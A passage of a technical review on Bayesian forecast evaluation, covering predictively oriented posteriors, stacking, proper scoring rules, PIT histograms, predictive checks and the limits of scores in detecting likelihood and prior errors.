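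To prevent this concentration, *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) changes what the score applies to. The ordinary posterior solves an optimisation problem over all distributions Q of the parameters. The table compares this problem with the one the paper proposes, where f_θ is the forecast with parameter θ.

| Posterior | Function to minimise over Q |
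|---|---|
| Ordinary | −(1/n) Σᵢ ∫ log f_θ(yᵢ) dQ(θ) + KL(Q, prior)/n |
| Predictively oriented | −(1/n) Σᵢ log ∫ f_θ(yᵢ) dQ(θ) + KL(Q, prior)/n |

KL(Q, prior) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the prior from Q. It penalises Q for moving away from the prior, and its influence fades as n grows. The two objectives differ only in where the logarithm is taken. The ordinary posterior minimises the average log score of the individual parameters' predictive distributions, while the predictively oriented posterior averages those distributions first and minimises the log score of the result.

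In the coin example, let Q put probability w on the 0.6 model. After 516 heads, the average score is 0.7071w + 0.7200(1 − w). This is a straight line in w that is lowest at w = 1, so only the fading penalty keeps w below 1. The score of the average is a curve that reaches its minimum of 0.6926 at w = 0.58, the stacking weight.

With the log score, the solution also satisfies

q(θ) ∝ π(θ) × exp[Σᵢ f_θ(yᵢ)/f_Q(yᵢ)]

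where q and π are the densities of Q and the prior, and f_Q is the averaged forecast. An observation that the average already forecasts well has a large denominator and therefore little influence. One that it forecasts badly raises the probability of any parameter value that could explain it. In the example with measurements around −2 and 2, the posterior therefore keeps probability near both values.

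McLatchie and colleagues allow any convex proper score and a learning rate that sets the score's weight relative to the prior. They prove three results for large samples. If averaging can reproduce the truth, the forecast's expected divergence from the truth goes to zero. If averaging helps but cannot reproduce the truth, the forecast approaches the best possible average and beats the Gibbs posterior based on the same score. If the model is correct, the forecast is worse than the Gibbs forecast by at most order log(n)/√n.

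That last limit is loose. After 100 measurements, the ordinary forecast of a normal mean has an expected divergence of 0.005 nats, while log(n)/√n is 0.46. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a noticeable loss when the model is correct.

A concentrated posterior doesn't prove that the model is correct. Suppose the truth is N(0, 0.5) and the likelihood is N(μ, 1). The forecast for any single μ is already too wide, and averaging over μ can only widen it. The best mixing distribution Q over μ therefore puts all its mass at μ = 0, and both the ordinary and the predictively oriented posteriors approach it.

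### Experiments with predictively oriented posteriors

McLatchie and colleagues simulated 1,000 points in a square with four quadrants. The label was always 0 in one quadrant, always 1 in the opposite one, and equally likely to be 0 or 1 in the other two. They fitted a logistic regression, which separates the labels with a straight boundary. The ordinary posterior concentrated on one boundary and gave overconfident forecasts in the random quadrants. The predictively oriented posterior mixed different boundaries, and its forecasts came close to the true probabilities. For example, a steep vertical boundary and a steep horizontal one give the same forecasts in two quadrants and opposite forecasts in the other two, where their average is one half.

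They also predicted the redshifts of about 78,000 galaxies and quasars from their brightness at different wavelengths, using a regression with 21 parameters. Redshifts have a long upper tail that the regression could not reproduce. In 10-fold cross-validation, the predictively oriented posterior had a better log score, and the share of outcomes inside its forecast intervals was closer to the stated level. The ordinary posterior's intervals contained too few outcomes at levels above 90 per cent. Both posteriors used the same likelihood, so the comparison doesn't show whether a longer-tailed likelihood would have done as well.

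In data on 5,988 golf putts, a logistic regression predicted success from distance. The predictively oriented posterior for the effect of distance had two peaks, which McLatchie and colleagues suggest may reflect two groups of golfers. The evidence for this is thin, because each putt has only one outcome and the score therefore depends only on the average success rate at each distance. A single group whose success rate doesn't follow a logistic curve could produce the same data.

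Computing these posteriors is difficult. The method simulates a set of parameter values that move in small random steps towards lower values of the objective, and each value's step depends on the positions of all the other values. McLatchie and colleagues acknowledge that simple versions need careful tuning and are not feasible for models with many parameters.

### Putting a prior on the weights

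Stacking gives a single set of weights, which can be erratic in small samples. Wadsworth and Niemi (2025), in *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization Using a Gibbs Posterior*, instead treat the weights as unknown parameters with a prior and build a Gibbs posterior from the CRPS of the mixture:

posterior of w ∝ prior of w × exp[−η × total CRPS of the mixture]

The learning rate η controls how quickly the data outweigh the prior. The method forecasts with the posterior mean of the weights. Like other Gibbs posteriors, this one concentrates as data accumulate, but each point it can concentrate on is a set of weights that defines a mixture of the component forecasts. Wadsworth and Niemi prove that the method converges to the weights with the lowest expected CRPS if the data are independent, the component forecasts are fixed and those weights are unique.

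The CRPS of a mixture is easy to compute from simulation draws. If Xₖ is a draw from forecast k, and the two draws in each pair are independent, then

CRPS = Σₖ wₖ E|Xₖ − y| − ½ Σⱼ Σₖ wⱼwₖ E|Xⱼ − X′ₖ|

The analyst can compute the expected distances once and reuse them for every set of weights. Because of the second sum, combining forecasts that are far apart improves the mixture's score, as long as the first sum doesn't rise by more.

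In a simulation, 65 per cent of the data came from N(3, 1) and the rest from N(6.5, 1), and the six candidates were normal distributions with means of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Bayesian model averaging put almost all its weight on one candidate after only 10 observations. The Gibbs method scored clearly better in larger samples.

It did less well when combining four forecasting models on simulated epidemics. A strong prior in favour of equal weights gave the lowest average scores in most weeks, although a vague prior gave better calibrated forecasts. Forecasters have long known that equal weights are hard to beat, because estimating the weights adds error.

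Wadsworth and Niemi then combined forecasts from FluSight, a competition run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They forecast flu hospitalisations one week ahead during the 2023–24 season. Each week they chose the weights from earlier results, giving recent weeks more influence. The table shows how the methods ranked by average CRPS in 53 regions. Score-based model averaging replaces the likelihood in BMA with a score, but scores each model separately.

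| Method | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbs posterior on weights | 31 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| BMA | 17 | 5 | 17 | 14 |
| Score-based model averaging | 5 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Equal weights | 0 | 1 | 16 | 36 |

These forecasts are for later weeks, so the method was not scored on the data used to choose its weights. But the regions shared one flu season and many of the same forecasting teams, so they are far from 53 independent tests. The analysis also left out teams that missed a week.

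### Models written by a language model

Large Language Bayes, a method that Justin Domke introduced in 2025, uses a language model to write many candidate statistical models from a description of a problem, then combines them by BMA. The true model is unlikely to be among them. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (Bhide, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) replaces BMA with stacking and adds a penalty for moving away from the BMA weights. It also replaces each LOO log density with a lower bound that is easier to compute. The bound can be closer to the true value for some models than for others, so the weights may favour those models.

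A language model wrote 250 programs for each of three tasks, predicting the yearly losses of US counties from hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires. Each task had 20 counties for fitting and 10 for testing. The last two columns give the elpd on the test counties, where higher is better.

| Task | Largest BMA weight | Largest stacking weights | BMA elpd | Stacking elpd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759, 0.238 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
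| Inland flood | 1.000 | 0.588, 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666, 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

Stacking spread the weight over more models but didn't improve the forecasts. The flood result casts doubt on Bhide and colleagues' claim that this spread better represents uncertainty about the model. Stacking moved 41 per cent of the weight to another program and the flood score didn't change in the third decimal place, which suggests that the two programs gave practically the same forecasts. The score of −370 is also very poor. Even if it is the total for all 10 counties, it averages −37 nats per county, so some of the losses were practically impossible under the models. Changing the weights can't correct this if all the candidate models share the fault.

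### What do these methods give up?

With Bayes' theorem, the current posterior becomes the prior for the next observation, so the analyst needs only that observation to update it. The method of Loaiza-Maya and colleagues keeps this property, because total scores add up in the same way as log-likelihoods. The predictively oriented posterior loses it, because each old observation's contribution to the formula for q(θ) depends on the averaged forecast, which changes when a new observation arrives. Ordinary stacking weights also have to be recomputed from scratch, since each new observation changes all the LOO densities.

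The weights are also no longer probabilities that each model is true. *Bayesian Aggregation* (Yao, 2019) interprets a model's stacking weight as approximately the share of observations that it forecasts best, provided the models' forecasts differ strongly almost everywhere. The approximation fails when the forecasts are more alike. The 0.6 model was better on the 51.6 per cent of flips that landed heads, but its stacking weight was 58 per cent. If the coin landed heads 60 per cent of the time, the weight would approach 100 per cent. Yao also warns that the model with the largest stacking weight is not always the best one to use alone, because it may forecast most observations slightly better than its rivals and the rest much worse.

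The spread of a predictively oriented posterior can also be misread. In the example with measurements around −2 and 2, the sample mean of 1,000 measurements has a standard error of 0.07, but the predictively oriented posterior for μ would still have a standard deviation of about 2, however many more measurements were added. This spread reflects variation in the measurements that no single value of μ can explain. A scientist interested in the overall mean could easily mistake it for uncertainty about that mean.

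A score also becomes a weaker check once the analyst has used it to choose the forecast. On the 1,000 coin flips, the stacked mixture has a total log score of 692.6, which is 0.5 nats better than the true probability of 0.5. On 1,000 new flips, it would score 0.5 nats worse than the true probability on average. The bias from reusing the data is larger with many models and little data, as it is in model selection.

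Fresh data remove this bias, but a model that scores well on them may still have faults that the chosen score hardly penalizes. Loaiza-Maya and colleagues showed this with simulated financial returns. The true returns were skewed, while the model assumed normal errors with a variance that depended on the previous return. They fitted the model to the log score and to two scores that focus on the lowest or highest tenth of returns. The table gives average scores for 2,000 one-step-ahead forecasts, with signs flipped so that lower is better.

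| Score used for fitting | Log score | Lower-tail score | Upper-tail score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score (ordinary Bayes) | 1.36 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Lower-tail score | 1.44 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Upper-tail score | 3.01 | 1.42 | 0.24 |

Fitting to the upper tail gave the best upper-tail score but made the forecast much worse elsewhere, including for large losses. A bank that checked only the upper-tail score would not have noticed. With a more flexible mixture of two models, the choice of score made little difference, which agrees with what Martin and colleagues found.

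### When the aim is to identify a model

BMA does work well for a different task, identifying which candidate model is true. Suppose a factory has two machines. Coins from one land heads with probability 0.4 and coins from the other with probability 0.6, and an inspector wants to know which machine made a given coin. Yao describes such a task as a decision with a reward of 1 for naming the true model and 0 otherwise. The expected reward for naming a model is its posterior probability, which is also its BMA weight, so the inspector should name the model with the largest weight.

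If the coin came from the 0.6 machine, 585 heads in 1,000 flips would be unremarkable, and the BMA odds would be about 10³⁰ to 1 in favour of that machine. Stacking would give it a weight of only 0.925, because the mixture that best matches 585 heads includes a little of the other model. In M-closed problems, BMA weights also give the best forecasts, on average over the prior.

The odds of 430,000 to 1 for the 0.6 model after 516 heads should not be trusted. That model predicts about 600 heads, and 516 is 5.4 standard deviations below that. The 0.4 model fits even worse. An analyst can add a third model in which the probability of heads is unknown, with a uniform prior from 0 to 1. Yao and colleagues prefer expanding the set of models in this way to stacking where it is practical. The third model forecasts heads with a probability of 0.516, the same as stacking, and the analyst can update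 it by Bayes' theorem. With equal prior probabilities for the three models, BMA would give it more than 70,000 times the weight of the 0.6 model.

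## Does the best score mean that the model fits?

A model can have the best score and still fit badly, because the ranking shows only that the other models did worse. After 516 heads in 1,000 flips of a fair coin, a model with a 0.6 probability of heads scored much better than one with 0.4, although both were wrong. The average score also depends on the entropy of the true distribution, which is unknown, so the score alone doesn't show how far a model is from the truth.

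No particular log score can mean "good enough", because the score depends even on the unit of measurement. Switching from metres to centimetres divides every density by 100 and so adds 4.6 nats to every log score, without making any forecast worse.

The lowest achievable score also depends on what the forecaster can know. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) reports a simulation of 10,000 days of weather. Each day had a state μ, drawn from N(0, 1), and an outcome drawn from N(μ, 1). A forecaster who saw μ and forecast N(μ, 1) had an average log score of 1.41. Another, who ignored μ and forecast the long-run distribution N(0, 2) every day, averaged 1.75. That is about the best possible score for a forecaster who can't observe μ, but a poor one for a forecaster who can.

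### Skill scores

Meteorologists make scores easier to interpret by comparing them with a reference forecast, usually the long-run distribution for that place and season. The skill score is

skill = (reference score − forecast score) / (reference score − optimal score)

The optimal score is usually what a forecaster who knew the outcome in advance would get, which is zero for the Brier score and the CRPS. Brier's ten rain forecasts scored 0.19, and a constant 30 per cent forecast would have scored 0.42, so the skill of Brier's forecasts was 1 − 0.19/0.42, or 0.55. A negative skill means that the reference forecast did better. This scaling helps to compare forecasters who worked in different places, because, as Gneiting and Raftery warn, a better raw score may only mean that the weather was easier to predict.

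A skill score still doesn't show whether a model fits. In the simulation, the forecaster who saw μ had an average CRPS of 0.56, compared with 0.78 for the long-run distribution. That is a skill of only 0.28, although no one could have forecast better from the same information.

Skill scores are also generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper. Suppose the reference forecast gives rain a probability of 0.3 and a forecaster believes the probability is 0.6. On a single day, announcing p gives a skill of 1 − (1 − p)²/0.49 if it rains and 1 − p²/0.09 if it doesn't. The reference has a smaller squared error on dry days, so dividing by it makes the forecaster's squared error count more than five times as much as on a rainy day. The forecaster therefore maximises expected skill by announcing 0.22 instead of 0.6.

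With many forecasts, one outcome barely affects the reference's average score, so the incentive weakens. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the incentive becomes negligible for the Brier skill score as the number of independent forecasts grows.

### Where do outcomes fall within their forecasts?

The most common tool for absolute assessment, or checking whether a single model fits, is the probability integral transform (PIT), which Dawid proposed for this purpose in 1984. The PIT value is F(y), where F is the forecast's cumulative distribution function and y is the outcome. It is the forecast probability of an outcome no higher than the one that occurred. The fifth measurement in the running example was 1, which has a PIT value of 0.63 under the free-mean forecast N(0.64, 1.2) and 0.84 under the fixed-mean forecast N(0, 1).

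If a continuous forecast is correct, its PIT value, F(y), is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. This is because F(y) is at most u exactly when y is at or below the forecast's u-quantile, which happens with probability u. One PIT value is almost no evidence of whether a forecast is correct, but a histogram of many should be flat if the forecasts are correct.

The table shows what happens when the truth is N(0, 1) and the forecast is wrong in a simple way.

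| Forecast | PIT below 0.1 | PIT from 0.4 to 0.6 | PIT above 0.9 | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 20% | 10% | Flat |
| Standard deviation 0.5, too narrow | 26% | 10% | 26% | U-shaped |
| Standard deviation 2, too wide | 0.5% | 39% | 0.5% | Humped |
| Mean 0.5 too low | 4% | 18% | 22% | Sloping upwards |

If the forecast's mean is too high, the histogram slopes downwards instead.

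These shapes are clues, but they can have other causes. Suppose a forecaster always has the right variance but centres the forecast 1 too high on half the days and 1 too low on the rest. Each end of the histogram then contains 20 per cent of the PIT values, and the U shape looks like a sign of forecasts that are too narrow.

### Four forecasters with flat histograms

A flat histogram doesn't prove that the forecasts are correct either, as two more forecasters in Gneiting and colleagues' simulation show. The "unfocused" one saw μ but forecast an equal mixture of N(μ, 1) and a second normal distribution, shifted up or down by 1 at random. The other, based on an example by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, made one of three errors, chosen at random each day: a centre 0.5 too high, a centre 0.5 too low, or a variance of 1.69 instead of 1.

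| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width of 90% intervals | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal, N(μ, 1) | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Long-run, N(0, 2) | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |

All four PIT histograms looked flat. The errors cancel in Hamill's case because the two opposite biases produce a U shape and the overly wide forecasts produce a hump.

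Separate histograms for different kinds of days can reveal such faults. On days when μ is above zero, 75 per cent of outcomes fall in the upper half of the long-run forecast, so the histogram for those days slopes.

Gneiting and colleagues recommend looking for the sharpest forecasts among those that are calibrated. They also construct forecasts that have uniform PIT values but are narrower on average than the true distributions, so choosing the narrowest forecast that passes a PIT check can favor a wrong forecast over the true one. A proper score avoids this problem because no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution.

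### Splitting a score into calibration and information

A proper score rewards both calibration and sharpness, and statisticians have known since the 1970s how to separate the two contributions. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.8 on half of all days and 0.2 on the other half. It actually rains on 70 per cent of the first group of days and 30 per cent of the second. The average squared error is 0.22, which splits into

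0.25 + 0.01 − 0.04

The 0.25 is the score from always forecasting the overall frequency of 0.5. The 0.01 is the penalty for miscalibration, the squared gap between 0.8 and 0.7 (or 0.2 and 0.3). The 0.04 is the reward for information, the squared gap between 0.7 (or 0.3) and the overall 0.5.

The same split works for any proper score. Collect all the occasions on which the forecaster issued a forecast F, and let G be the distribution of outcomes on those occasions. The expected score of F there is the entropy of G plus the divergence of F from G. The long-run distribution L would have scored the entropy of G plus the divergence of L from G. Averaged over all occasions, the score of L is simply the entropy of L. Subtracting one from the other gives

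average score = entropy of L + miscalibration − information

where miscalibration is the average divergence of F from G, and information is the average divergence of L from G.

In the weather simulation, the entropy of L is 1.766 nats. The table applies the formula to two of the forecasters and to a third who sees μ but always centres the forecast 0.5 too low.

| Forecast | Miscalibration | Information | Expected log score |
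|---|---|---|---|
| N(μ, 1) | 0 | 0.347 | 1.419 |
| N(μ − 0.5, 1) | 0.125 | 0.347 | 1.544 |
| N(0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 1.766 |

The biased forecaster has a sloping PIT histogram and would fail a calibration check that the long-run forecaster passes, yet it scores 0.22 nats better. The split also shows what to repair in each forecast. Adding 0.5 to the centre of the biased forecast would remove its whole penalty, while the long-run forecaster needs a model that uses μ. With real data, forecasts seldom repeat exactly, so the analyst has to group similar ones to estimate the split, and the estimate depends on the grouping.

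### Three intervals that all cover 95 per cent

Gneiting and Raftery used a simulated time series to show why coverage is not enough for interval forecasts. Given the current value x, the next value has the distribution N(x/2, (1 + x/2)²), so its spread changes from one step to the next. They compared three ways to construct 95 per cent intervals over 100,000 forecasts:

- The conditional interval runs between the 2.5 and 97.5 per cent quantiles of the true distribution given x.
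- The fixed interval uses the same quantiles of the long-run distribution and ignores x.
- The shortest interval has the smallest average width that still achieves 95 per cent coverage overall.

Each interval's score was its width plus a penalty if the outcome fell outside it. For a 95 per cent interval, the penalty was 40 times the distance from the outcome to the nearer end. This interval score is proper, so a forecaster does best on average by reporting the true quantiles.

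| Interval | Coverage | Average width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Shortest | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |
| Fixed | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |

(The printed scores appear to be doubled. For normal forecasts with an average width of 4.00, the formula gives 4.77. Doubling all three doesn't affect the ranking.)

The shortest interval is narrower on average because it covers too few outcomes when the next value is hardest to predict. It covers only 82 per cent of outcomes when the standard deviation is 3, and it shrinks to a single point when the standard deviation is 7.36 or more. It makes up for this by covering more than 95 per cent when the standard deviation is small. An analyst who looked only at coverage and average width would have chosen it over the correct interval.

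A model trained with a proper score can also have poor coverage. Greenbury, Jersakova and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems*, compared neural networks that forecast simulated fluids and chemical reactions. Some were trained with the CRPS, and others were generative models that turn random noise into forecasts. Both kinds of training aim, in theory, at the correct distribution for each quantity, but the CRPS-trained networks usually had better coverage than generative models that worked on compressed data. They measured coverage directly because a forecast's average spread can match its average error even when its intervals contain the wrong share of outcomes.

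### Checking a feature of the whole data set

Each PIT value concerns one observation, but an analyst may also care about a feature of the whole data set, such as its average, its largest value or the number of zeros. According to *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (2026), a predictive check needs a distribution for simulating data sets, a diagnostic that summarises each one, and a real data set for comparison. The p-value is the share of simulated data sets whose diagnostic is at least as large as that of the real data set.

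A prior predictive check simulates data from the model before it has been fitted. Box used this check, and an average of 5 over four measurements failed it. *Prior-Posterior Derived-Predictive Consistency Checks for Post-Estimation Calculated Quantities of Interest (QOI-Check)* (2024) describes another use, in which analysts look at the simulations before collecting any data to see whether the prior agrees with what experts know. With a prior variance of 10,000, half of the simulated measurements would be more than 67 units from zero, and an analyst who expects values near 1 would notice this at once. But Box's check of the average would not detect the problem with this prior, because an average of 0.8 or 5 is unsurprising under such a wide distribution.

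A posterior predictive check simulates from the fitted model instead. If the four measurements average 5, the posterior is N(4, 0.2), and the average of four simulated measurements follows N(4, 0.45). The p-value is 0.07, which is much weaker evidence of a problem than the prior check's 8 in a million. With the wide prior, the posterior is centred very close to 5 and the p-value is 0.5.

Critics object that this uses the data twice, once to fit the model and again to test it. Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, give an example in which the check fails badly. They fitted a normal model with an unknown mean and known variance to data from the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. As the data grew, the p-value for the average approached 0.5, just as it would with normal data. The check measured only how close the posterior mean was to the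 sample mean, and the two are close in any large sample.

The p-values are also hard to interpret because they tend to cluster around 0.5 when the model is correct, so a value of 0.1 may be much more surprising than it looks.

Whether a check detects a misfit depends heavily on the diagnostic. In the running example, the scatter of the measurements around their own average doesn't depend on μ, so fitting μ can't hide a misfit in the scatter. The four measurements' squared deviations sum to 1.40, and 71 per cent of simulated data sets have a larger sum, so the noise variance of 1 passes. Moran and colleagues acknowledge that a different diagnostic, such as the maximum, would have exposed the misfit to the Cauchy data. But in a complicated model, an analyst may not know which diagnostics the fitting doesn't affect.

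### Testing on held-out data

Some statisticians have proposed recalibrating the p-values so that they are uniform when the model is correct. Moran and colleagues show that recalibration doesn't necessarily help detect a wrong model. In their Cauchy example, the recalibrated p-values were uniform for both normal and Cauchy data.

Their alternative, the holdout predictive check, fits the model to one part of the data and compares simulations from it with the rest. They prove that its p-values are approximately uniform in large samples if the model is correct and the diagnostic is approximately normal. The check also detects the Cauchy data. With 1,000 observations in each half and a noise variance of 1, the averages of the two halves should differ by about 0.05 under the model. The average of Cauchy observations does not converge as the sample grows, so the typical difference is 2.

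They then measured how often the checks detected overfitting in a regression with 50 observations and 100 predictors. The likelihood had the correct form, but the prior variance of the coefficients ranged from small to much too large. Over 100 simulated data sets for each prior variance, the holdout p-values were close to uniform for small variances and close to zero for large ones. Posterior p-values stayed near 0.5 at every prior variance, and recalibration spread them out without leading to rejection. A prior predictive check also rejected the widest priors, but only at larger variances than the holdout check did.

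Splitting the data has the usual drawbacks of a held-out test set, and the analyst also can't use diagnostics that require all the observations together.

### PIT values from leave-one-out forecasts

LOO avoids most of these drawbacks. For the measurement of 1.7 in the running example, the forecast fitted to the other three measurements gives a PIT value of 0.88. The forecast fitted to all four gives 0.83, because including 1.7 in the fit shifts the forecast towards it.

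However, LOO-PIT values aren't independent, since each observation helps to determine the forecasts for all the others. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (Tesso and Vehtari, 2026) proves that this dependence grows with the complexity of the model relative to the amount of data. The dependence makes the histogram flatter than independent values would, so standard tests rarely reject a model. In one setting with a suitable model, a test designed to reject the model 5 per cent of the time did so for only 0.2 per cent of 5,000 simulated data sets. A new test that allows for the dependence rejected it for 4.8 per cent.

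The new tests calculate a p-value for each PIT value or its rank, convert the p-values to a Cauchy scale and average them. Because the Cauchy distribution has heavy tails, correlation between the p-values has little effect on the result when the evidence against the model is strong.

To measure power, Tesso and Vehtari simulated 50 groups of five observations and fitted a model with normal noise and a separate mean for each group. They again used 5,000 data sets per setting. The new tests generally detected heavy-tailed and skewed data more often than rival methods that test individual draws from the posterior, with the largest advantage for heavy tails. But when the data had lighter tails than the normal distribution, the new tests' power fell to zero, so passing them is no evidence against light tails.

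They also tested models of counts. For these, the PIT value is a random point within the jump in the cumulative distribution function at the observed count. The new tests were usually better at detecting counts that varied more than a binomial or Poisson likelihood allows. The results were more mixed when most of the uncertainty in the forecasts came from noise rather than from the parameters. In simulations based on a cannabis treatment trial with 128 participants, one of the new tests did worse than a rival method and another did slightly better.

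### What does a failed check suggest?

With plenty of data for each parameter, the prior has little influence on the forecasts, so a PIT histogram that isn't flat suggests a problem with the likelihood. Tesso and Vehtari show that in this case the distribution of PIT values approaches the one produced by the best-fitting parameter value, and more data won't flatten it. LOO and ordinary posterior PIT values then agree closely, so using the same data to fit and check the model hardly matters for this check.

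The shape of the PIT histogram can suggest a better likelihood. Suppose again that half the measurements come from N(−2, 1) and half from N(2, 1), while the model's forecast is close to N(0, 1). The lowest and highest tenths of the histogram each contain 38 per cent of the values. If an analyst raises the noise variance so that the forecast becomes N(0, 5), the expected log score improves from 3.42 to 2.22, and those tenths contain 9.7 per cent each, close to the expected 10. But only 7 per cent of the values fall between 0.4 and 0.6, instead of 20. That gap suggests two groups, and a likelihood that includes them could lower the score to 2.05.

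With little data for each parameter, a failed check may reflect the prior rather than the likelihood, as in the regression with 100 predictors. Comparing several checks can help locate the problem. If four measurements average 5 and their scatter is typical under the model, the prior check of the average fails while the check of the scatter passes. The analyst should then suspect the prior mean of 0, or an error that shifted all four measurements, before changing the noise distribution.

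## Which errors in the likelihood and prior does a score miss?

Scores and predictive checks both evaluate a model by the probabilities it gives to data. If two models give every possible data set the same probability, no score or check can distinguish them, even if their assumptions about causes or parameters differ. Other errors change the forecasts, but only for data the analyst hasn't collected.

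### Models that make identical forecasts

Suppose each measurement comes from N(a + b, 1), and the prior treats a and b as independent, each N(0, 1). The data depend only on the sum, and under this prior the difference a − b is independent of the sum. The posterior for a − b is therefore N(0, 2), the same as its prior, after any number of measurements. Moving that prior to N(10, 2) would raise the estimate of a by 5 and lower that of b by 5 without changing any forecast. The marginal likelihood would also stay the same, although Fong and Holmes found it very sensitive to the width of other priors.

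*Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) gives the general rule. If the data directly inform only some parameters, the distribution of the rest given those parameters is the same after the data as before. The posterior for a − b can still move if the prior links it to the sum. With a prior variance of 4 for a and 1 for b, learning the sum reduces the variance of a − b from 5 to 3.2. This narrowing depends entirely on how the prior divides the sum between a and b, so it does not show that the data have tested the prior on a − b.

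Two models can also have the same distribution for all the data but different causal directions. In one, X follows N(0, 1) and Y is X plus independent N(0, 1) noise. In the other, Y follows N(0, 2) and X is half of Y plus independent N(0, 0.5) noise. Both give X a variance of 1, Y a variance of 2 and the pair a covariance of 1, so the joint normal distribution is the same. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) gives formulas for reversing any linear normal model in this way.

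If someone sets X to 3, the first model predicts that Y follows N(3, 1). The second predicts that Y still follows N(0, 2), because changing X does not affect Y. If the first model is right, the second model's forecast is worse by 2.35 nats on average, but no amount of passive observation would reveal this error.

This equivalence holds for fixed parameter values, and a prior can break it. According to *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection* (2023), only BGe priors keep the two linear normal models equivalent. Under any other prior, a score can favour one causal direction. Suppose both models fix the variances of the cause and the noise at 1 and leave only the slope unknown. The first model then fits exactly, and the second is 0.25 nats worse per pair. If a change of units multiplies X by √2 and divides Y by √2, the variances of X and Y swap and the second model leads by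 0.25 nats. The evidence about direction therefore comes from an assumption about scale, and it is useful only if the analyst has reason to believe that assumption.

### Faults that cancel each other

A score evaluates the likelihood and the prior together, so errors in the two can cancel out. Suppose hospitals' average results vary as N(0, 1), and patients' results vary around their hospital's average with a variance of 1. An analyst uses too narrow a likelihood (variance 0.5) and too wide a prior for the hospital averages (variance 1.5). For the first patient at a new hospital, the correct forecast is N(0, 1 + 1) and the analyst's is N(0, 0.5 + 1.5), so both are N(0, 2) and receive the same score.

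The table shows how much worse, in nats, each forecast scores on average than the correct model's forecast when the analyst has already seen some patients at that hospital.

| Earlier patients | Both faults | Only the prior too wide | Only the likelihood too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.012 | 0.023 |
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.007 | 0.139 |
| 4 | 0.156 | 0.002 | 0.152 |
| 100 | 0.153 | 0.000005 | 0.153 |

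If the data contain one patient per hospital, the analyst can observe only the first row. Correcting either fault alone would make the score worse, so someone who changed the model one step at a time and kept only changes that improved the score would keep both faults. The faults matter when rating the hospitals. If a hospital's only patient has a result of 3, the correct estimate of the hospital's average is 1.5, but the analyst's estimate is 2.25, with a smaller standard deviation.

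The two faults can be told apart in later rows, where the loss from the wide prior almost disappears after 100 patients but the loss from the narrow likelihood remains. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) notes that, when the unknown is a normal mean, the forecast variance approaches the noise variance as data accumulate. The likelihood sets that noise variance.

A prior can lose its influence on forecasts but still affect the posterior for the parameters. In the a + b model with 100 measurements, raising the prior variances of a and b from 1 to 100 changes the forecast variance only from 1.00995 to 1.01000, but it raises the posterior standard deviation of a from 0.71 to 7.07. Further measurements of the sum would hardly reduce that standard deviation.

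### Events too rare to appear in the data

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.001 in each case, and a rival forecast gives it a probability of 0.0001. In 100 independent cases, there is a 90 per cent chance that the event never happens. The true forecast then has a total log score of 0.100 and the rival has 0.010 (lower is better), so the wrong forecast scores better by 0.09 nats. If the event happens once, the true forecast scores better by 2.21 nats. The true forecast's expected advantage over 100 cases is 0.14 nats, all of it from the one sample in ten that contains an event.

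When no event occurs, the rival forecast scores better by the same amount in every case, so the paired standard error of the difference is zero. An analyst who trusted it would be certain that the wrong forecast was better.

Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, use 0.001 as the true probability because it is close to estimates of the chance of a strong earthquake near L'Aquila, in Italy, in the days before one struck. They put a confidence interval around the expected score difference and allow for the conclusion that neither forecast is preferable. The score difference takes one value if an event occurs and another if it doesn't, so its expectation depends only on the probability of an event. After 100 cases without an event, the standard exact 95 per cent interval for that probability runs from 0 to 0.036. The forecast of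 0.001 has the better expected log score if the real probability is above about 0.0004, which lies inside the interval, so the data don't show which forecast is better.

Under the log score, the expected difference would reach two standard errors after about 10,800 cases, including about 11 events. Under the Brier score, it would take about 19,700 cases, because that score measures absolute differences between probabilities, which are tiny here. *The problem with the Brier score* gives a more extreme example. If an event has a probability of 0.1, a forecast of zero has a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 0.25, even though the forecast of zero has an infinite expected log score.

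Even with unlimited data, a score may barely penalize errors in the probabilities of very large outcomes. An insurer, for example, might care about the tail index γ of its claims. The probability of a claim above x falls roughly like x^(−1/γ), so it falls more slowly when γ is larger. Suppose the true index is 0.5, and the forecast is the true distribution except for a one-in-a-million chance of drawing from a distribution with an index of 1. The forecast then has an infinite mean, while the true mean is finite. But the forecast density is never below 0.999999 times the true density, so its expected log score is at most about a millionth of a nat worse. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, cite proofs that every proper score has this weakness.

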